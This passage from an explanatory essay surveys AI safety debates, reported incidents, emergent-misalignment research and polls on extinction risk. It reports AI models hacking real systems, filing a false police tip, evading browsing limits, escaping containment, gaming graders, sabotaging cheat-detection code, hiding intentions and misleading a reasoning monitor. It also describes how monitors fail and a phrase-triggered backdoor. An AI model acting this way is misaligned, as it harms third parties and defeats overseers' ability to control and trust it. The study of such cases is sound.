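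That difference doesn't prove that recognising a test improved the model's behaviour, since something else might have affected both the answer and the blackmail. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found more direct evidence by altering models' reasoning. Models secretly broke rules less often when their reasoning included the thought that they were being tested for alignment. Training had cut such rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

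An honest model can also behave differently in use than in testing because the test left something out. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, so a developer who tested agents only on their own would have badly underestimated cheating in teams. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects short tests to miss more as models improve, because some problems appear only in large groups of agents, on long tasks, or in models that remember earlier work.

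Overseers can also look for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is getting harder.

A bad test result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model blackmails someone in a test, its developers have found a problem they can work on. If it behaves well, it may have recognised the test, or the test may not have resembled the work it will actually do. This supports Christiano's view that experiments teach people a lot, but it also means that a long run of good results could give them a false sense of safety.

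### A wait before each model helps to build the next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI down so that safety work can keep up. He made the general case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a much more capable new model could not be used to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

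Such a rule would create a checkpoint between generations of models. Without it, a company can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. If the new model has an undetected fault, it may pass the fault on, or even plant errors in its successor's training data. With the rule, an older, better-understood model would do that work during the wait while people tested the new one. Amodei would also let the government act on a bad test result by blocking the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

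The wait offers much less protection against an AI that can already take over by itself. Testers have to run the model to test it, and a rule against using it for research won't contain it if it can escape from the test. The proposal is more useful before that point, when people can still learn something and have time to act on it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, which helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

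In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model of AI progress. The gain is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the true gain is slightly larger.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments could be right, since six weeks can use up much of a company's lead over its competitors and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out how well prepared people are when it arrives. Fixing 18,000 security issues should help people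 stay in control even if dangerous AI arrives no later than it otherwise would.

Waiting periods do better in the model because they apply again with each improvement. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

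Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The estimated delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year.

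Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic is six generations from an AI it can't stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never "precisely zero".

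These estimates measure how long a wait delays AI, but the wait's value as a checkpoint also depends on what people do during it. Under annawang's version of the rule, a developer would give an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period, perhaps ten days at first and up to 90 later. The fingerprint would make it harder to test one version and then use another.

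Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that companies should have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor. He reasons that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in charge of training the next one. Public release would expose a model to a far wider range of situations than any laboratory could invent, most of them real. It would also give criminals access, so Patel would let companies finish their safeguards against misuse first. An AI waiting for a better opportunity could still behave well for all 90 days.

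## What single design errors have done in real AI systems

Patience of that kind is hard to test for, but most of the errors that AI companies have reported immediately changed how a system behaved. Someone reversed a sign, brought back some old instructions or left a network connection open, and the system misbehaved. We can't infer from these cases what an AI able to take over would do, but they show how much harm small errors have caused so far and how quickly people noticed and undid them.

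### A reversed sign

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue stories cheerfully. Its score for each continuation was a reward model's prediction of how human raters would judge it, minus the usual penalty for straying from natural text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers, while reorganising their code, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

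The bug reversed the sign of the whole score and also the sign of the penalty for unnatural text within it. For the penalty, the two reversals cancelled out, so the model still had to write fluently while it learned to produce whatever people would rate lowest. If only the whole score had been reversed, unnatural text would have been rewarded too, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the story had an innocent opening.

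The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. The harm was a spoiled training run and some unpleasant text for the raters to read, and the raters had no way to stop the training. The researchers suggested giving raters a way to halt it, like the cord that any worker at a Toyota plant can pull to stop the production line.

This is about the best real example of the fragility claim. A tiny mistake produced a result close to the worst possible by the system's own measure. A safeguard made it worse by preventing the output from becoming gibberish, which would have bothered nobody.

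The same project contained a much milder error. The researchers told people rating summaries to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. One model then copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time when it summarised news articles, and the researchers' quality checks missed this. The theory of omitted values would predict this loss of originality. But 29 of the 30 summaries the researchers checked were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before the training, because sentences copied from an article are usually true. In both cases, the size of the mistake was a poor guide to the damage it did.

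### Two faulty updates

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

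So there may have been no single error to find, and a reviewer who tested each change separately could have approved them all.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them based on the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, whether users approved, and a flattering model does well on both. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery either. The expert testers' judgement was the only safeguard that didn't share this weakness.

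OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Nobody has counted how many of them the update harmed, and restoring the old model couldn't undo any harm from advice that users had already acted on. The company has since added tests for flattery, and says it will now block a launch over bad behaviour even when the user trials look good.

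Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 7 July 2025, an update brought back instructions that xAI had retired. These instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A Turkish court blocked some of its posts.

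xAI said the old instructions were active for 16 hours. The company switched off Grok's public replies, tested which lines were responsible and removed them, then apologised on 12 July. The error was easy to reverse because the underlying model hadn't changed, but that also means a few sentences of instructions were enough to make a product used by millions of people produce hate speech.

xAI had received a warning. In May 2025 somebody altered Grok's instructions without permission, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. The company promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, a different change to the instructions got through.

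### Tests that reached the real world

In the most harmful of these cases, Anthropic told several Claude models that they had no internet access during hacking tests, but they did. Companies run these tests to measure how well a model can hack, by hiding secret text on a target machine and asking the model to retrieve it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the internet connection open.

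Four models broke into real systems in a total of seven test runs. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

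Anthropic reported three of the four incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as mostly operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models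 had explained away evidence and pursued their task recklessly. The open connection was therefore one error that exposed a second, the models' recklessness, which pre-release testing had missed.

The models stayed within the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, work with other agents or pursue some goal of their own, which fits what Barak calls bounded misalignment. It also found that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the claim that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

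Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of less serious cases: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

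On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the forms it submitted was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the instructions that were meant to prevent such actions. They told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

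The missing line is only part of the explanation, because most people given the same list would know not to invent a witness statement about a murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The website's spam filter, not a safeguard of Anthropic's, had stopped the tip from being forwarded, so investigators wasted no time on it. Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

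OpenAI had its own containment failure on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The gap gave it limited internet access. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

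OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually search for holes in the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would be about 250 times faster than in September, if the system works and someone gives the order.

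| Case | Error | Reach | Time to detection | Correction | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI story model, 2019 | Reversed sign in the reward | One training run | Until training finished | Researchers found the bug | A spoiled run; explicit text shown to raters |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training changes that together encouraged flattery | Default model of a service with 500 million weekly users | About three days from first rollout | Old version restored in about a day | Support for delusions and bad ideas; total unknown |
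| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions back in use | Public replies on X | Less than a day | Replies switched off, instructions removed | Hateful public posts |
| Claude hacking tests, 2026 | Internet connection left open | Seven test runs, including one package installed on 15 outside systems | About seven months for the January incident | Better isolation and live monitoring | Break-ins, copied data, deleted records |
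| Claude false tip, July 2026 | Instructions that didn't forbid submitting forms | One police website | Police informed after 81 days | Website had already marked it as spam | Minimal |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Gap in an internet filter | Limited internet access | 15 minutes, then 2.5 hours to stop | Training paused, containment rebuilt | An 11-day pause in training |

Companies found the two faulty updates within hours or days, partly because the public could see the results and complain. Errors in automated tests went unnoticed much longer when the only record was a transcript that nobody had read. The September escape is the exception, because a monitor was set up to detect that kind of breach. As companies hand more of their research to AI agents, more errors will happen out of public view, and companies can't count on customers to report them.

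### When a narrow flaw spreads

In these cases the fault was mostly confined to one kind of behaviour. GPT-4o flattered people, for instance, but nobody reported that it also sabotaged their code. Experiments show, however, that a narrow flaw in training can sometimes affect a much wider range of behaviour.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The version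 published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

The intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself. In one comparison, the user said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were the same, but the model trained on them didn't become broadly misaligned. This may be because training on secretly harmful answers makes a model more like a character who would give them, while training on the classroom version doesn't.

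Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then showed misalignment on other subjects, but only when the request contained the phrase. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model thoroughly without finding the misalignment.

Other researchers soon got similar results with different flaws. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

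In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was linked to morally bad characters and predicted emergent misalignment. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. If a small dataset can easily spread a flaw through a model, another small dataset may also easily remove it, once somebody knows the flaw is there.

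*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, with the harmful answer marked as the better one, also preferred harmful answers in seven other subjects. Its preferences reversed more completely than those of the underlying language model did when trained on the same data. Narrow training of any kind, even on harmless data, first moved the model's internal representations of good and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful data then pushed the harmful answers over to the side that earns a positive score.

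The result resembles that of OpenAI's reversed sign, but here the code is correct, so no programmer could find the fault by reading it. The experiment is more extreme than a typical accident because all 1,000 pairs were harmful. An ordinary dataset would usually contain many good examples alongside a bad batch.

An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to real conditions. The researchers gave an experimental model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so the grader records a pass. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Claude's real training that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same point, began to misbehave in other ways. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it hid its intentions,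 cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

When the researchers asked the model to work on code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. This partial fix was arguably worse than none, because it would have reassured a developer who tested the model mainly by chatting with it.

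Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last measure cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time. It changed what the bad behaviour implied about the model, as the classroom explanation did in Betley's experiment. Anthropic has begun using this method to train Claude.

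Because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks with known loopholes, this study doesn't show how often an ordinary training run goes wrong like this. It does give some reason to think that cheating on a programming test can affect a model's behavior beyond the test. There is also a separate risk that other agents will copy the cheat, as they did in Vaid's experiments.

### What recovery depended on

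This record is encouraging for people who expect to make AI safe by trial and error. None of these errors led to a lasting loss of control, and the companies changed something specific after nearly every one. Anthropic has also measured some progress. When it recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 attack in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

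These failures are also evidence against the zero-failure claim as a rule for today's systems. Several were serious, and people survived them without much trouble. Yampolskiy can reply that they happened at wealthy companies with many safety researchers, as his rule that systems eventually fail would predict. But his argument was always about AI powerful enough for one failure to be final, and none of these systems was that powerful.

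Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar answer. People recovered by restoring an old model, deleting some instructions or closing a connection. Those remedies work when the old version still exists and the new one can't interfere. A system able to take over might first copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators that nothing was wrong. Mythos 5 did the latter on a small scale, apparently without trying, when its reasoning misled the monitor. OpenAI's automatic shutdown also failed, but on that occasion two and a half hours made little difference.

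Companies also sometimes failed to learn from earlier errors. Grok's instructions went wrong twice in two months, and Forkast counts the September escape as OpenAI's second in three months. Anthropic believes its four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. As in the Hugging Face incident, a leading company failed to apply ordinary security measures that would have been enough to prevent the problem.

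All of this evidence comes from errors that somebody noticed and a company chose to publish. Anthropic has made the most serious attempt to find the rest. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as bad. If it could detect only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four, so it probably catches most break-ins of this kind. This test overstates the search's reliability a little, because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search. The first stage would also have discarded any transcript without signs of internet access, whatever else the model did in it.

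## How the public and donors respond to extinction warnings

People on every side of this dispute make claims about how audiences react, as well as about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book for the general public, hoping to build support for a treaty. Ball thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from fraud and deepfakes. MacAskill worries that demands for a total halt put off people who would support milder measures. These claims are easier to test than most claims in the dispute because researchers can survey people now.

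A warning can convince people that a danger is real without making it a priority for them or changing what they do. Someone in an earthquake zone may believe that a big earthquake is coming, but worry more about the rent and never store any water. Most of the evidence on AI warnings is about whether people believe them. There is less on how people rank the danger against their other concerns, and very little on what they do about it.

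### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

The charge that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms is older than Ball's articles, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had already tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would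 matter.

The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range.

Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points in the same two experiments, whereas they should have fallen if these headlines crowded out other worries. The second rise could easily be chance, however, after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI more likely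 to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about whether extinction warnings displace those issues in newspapers and parliaments. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction could take up more of both without changing how much any reader worries about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this kind of crowding out in legislation and found little sign of it, though they had only a few examples.

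### Fear, hope and an evening at Harvard

In an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna compared ways of giving the warning by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. One version focused only on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

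The fearful article raised people's estimates of the existential risk from AI the most. Nine per cent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. Its effects would probably have been larger if readers had found it as credible as the hopeful article.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, and people who felt more fear tended to support regulation more. The result is therefore less clear than some accounts suggest, such as the automatic summary beneath Johanna's forum post, which reported that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". The hopeful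 article seems to have done well because readers found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation would work.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. One commenter added that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

The experiment also illustrates why a message's effect on people is no evidence that the message is true. Both groups were rating the same danger, though one had read a fearful article and the other a hopeful one. People might worry about a harmless food colouring after reading a vivid article about it, but not about asbestos after reading a dull leaflet.

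A survey from Harvard should be read with caution as support for Yudkowsky and Soares. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an event about their book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

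On average, they first put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and afterwards at 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven broad ranges. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This could have happened because Soares's arguments were sound and the newcomers hadn't met them before, or because the arguments had flaws that only the experts could see. Only two experts changed their estimates, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

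The design has other weaknesses. No comparison group heard a different talk, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also very unusual. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was 50 per cent, whereas AI researchers had given 5 per cent in 2023 in answer to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded.

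An older study of the general public gave similar results. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed Dutch and American participants articles and videos about the danger. Afterwards, more of them listed AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Few people seem to have thought of this unprompted. In a comment on Johanna's post, someone from the Observatory put public awareness at 7 per cent in early 2023 and 12 per cent by mid-year.

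### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners want people who are concerned to go on to sign petitions and write to their representatives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would get people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

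Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most population groups, but adults aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive and placed it fourth.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message excellent, but it measures only relative appeal. Someone who would sign a petition for any of the 18 causes could give the same answers as someone who would sign none, and participants didn't have to sign anything. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health, for instance, scored low mainly because of one odd message about AI as a therapist, and would have scored about average without it. A better-written warning about extinction might also score higher, although the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

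The winning theme, jobs, also has a problem. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak showing of extinction, though they concede that they have no direct evidence for any of them in the case of AI. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that nobody has experienced. The first reason is doubtful. If people avoided the subject of death, reading about extinction shouldn't make them more concerned, but it did in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna. More likely, extinction does worry people when someone brings it up, but losing a job worries them more.

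*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the theory because it moved public opinion by showing a disaster almost as hard to imagine. The paper's explanation is that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That may be right, but one could find a special explanation like this for almost any exception.

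The researchers are also campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take the danger of extinction seriously and say that early warnings moved them to act. They plan to win support by talking about jobs and children, and then press for measures such as independent audits and testing before release, which would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The test supports a strategy they already favoured, so it would be good for someone else to repeat it. The strategy is also risky, because people who join a campaign to protect jobs may feel misled if they learn that its organisers were mostly worried about extinction.

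### The message nobody has tested

None of these studies tests how people respond to the claim that AI safety must be perfect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's articles warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and none of Trippenbach's 18 messages called for perfect safety. The Harvard event probably came closest, since the book argues that humanity gets only one attempt, but the survey covered the whole evening and can't show which argument changed anyone's mind.

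Polls don't show whether the public thinks AI safety must be near-perfect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it "without proper safeguards". A respondent could take "proper" to mean anything from a reasonable effort to a mathematical proof.

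In a simple experiment, all participants would read that AI might cause human extinction. One group would then read that each safeguard lowers the risk, while another would read that a single failure would be final and that only perfect safety is enough. Researchers would compare how many people in each group supported new safety rules, a complete ban, or doing nothing.

The demand for perfect safety might convince people that only a ban makes sense, which is what Yampolskiy would want, or that nothing can be done. Johanna's results give some reason to worry about the second possibility, because people's support for regulation seemed to depend partly on whether they thought it would work.

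### What polls have found

Many people agree that AI may end humanity when a pollster brings up the idea. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions were to come true at some point in the future. Twenty per cent thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 34 per cent thought it somewhat likely, a total of 53 per cent after rounding.

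Other answers in the same poll suggest that these weren't firm forecasts. Only 47 per cent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 5 per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative. While 61 per cent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, 63 per cent thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent must have agreed with both. The question about these predictions had no "not sure" option, which may have led people who had never thought about them to guess.

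The phrase "at some point in the future" also matters because it covers the next thousand years as well as the next ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, which may be one reason their participants seemed less worried about extinction.

People also rank AI fairly low when they compare it with other threats. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens taken ten weeks before the other poll, let people name up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was named by 55 per cent, climate change by 34 per cent, a pandemic by 26 per cent and an asteroid by 22 per cent. Only 16 per cent named AI, about the same as a volcano or tsunami. If more than half of Americans were firmly convinced that AI would destroy humanity, far more of them would surely have put it in their top three.

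Far fewer people also worry about extinction than about more immediate harms from technology. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84 per cent for misinformation and 83 per cent for privacy. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI of any kind ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. That was in June 2025, before the events that put extinction on the front pages.

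Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had spent three years on the initial training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the next few weeks, several pollsters asked about extinction.

Anadolu Agency's *Anket* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll, 17 per cent of respondents thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent thought the risk seriously high, and a third thought it moderate, about 70 per cent in all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published the same day, gives a lower figure. Nearly half of the worried group chose "moderate", which could mean a risk of 30 per cent or of 1 per cent.

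Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which is closer to Nielsen's fear of people misusing an obedient AI than to Yudkowsky's fear of a disobedient one.

These polls can't show that Coxon caused the high figures, because Amodei called for a slowdown in the same month, with support from the heads of other AI companies. The pollsters also used different questions from those YouGov had asked a year earlier. Being concerned about a threat is a much weaker response than thinking it likely, so the difference between 53 per cent in 2025 and 73 per cent in 2026 doesn't mean that worry rose by 20 points.

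Repeated questions are better for measuring change, and their results are mixed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who said each year that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. That share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, after three years of prominent warnings. This question isn't about extinction, though, and Pew asked it before Coxon resigned. Over a similar period, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent.

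In 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried then, but according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has since risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. Since both groups have lived through the same news, people may be taking their cue from politicians, as President Trump opposes slowing AI down, but the figures alone can't establish that.

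### From worry to action

Most people who worry about AI want governments to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 per cent held that view and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

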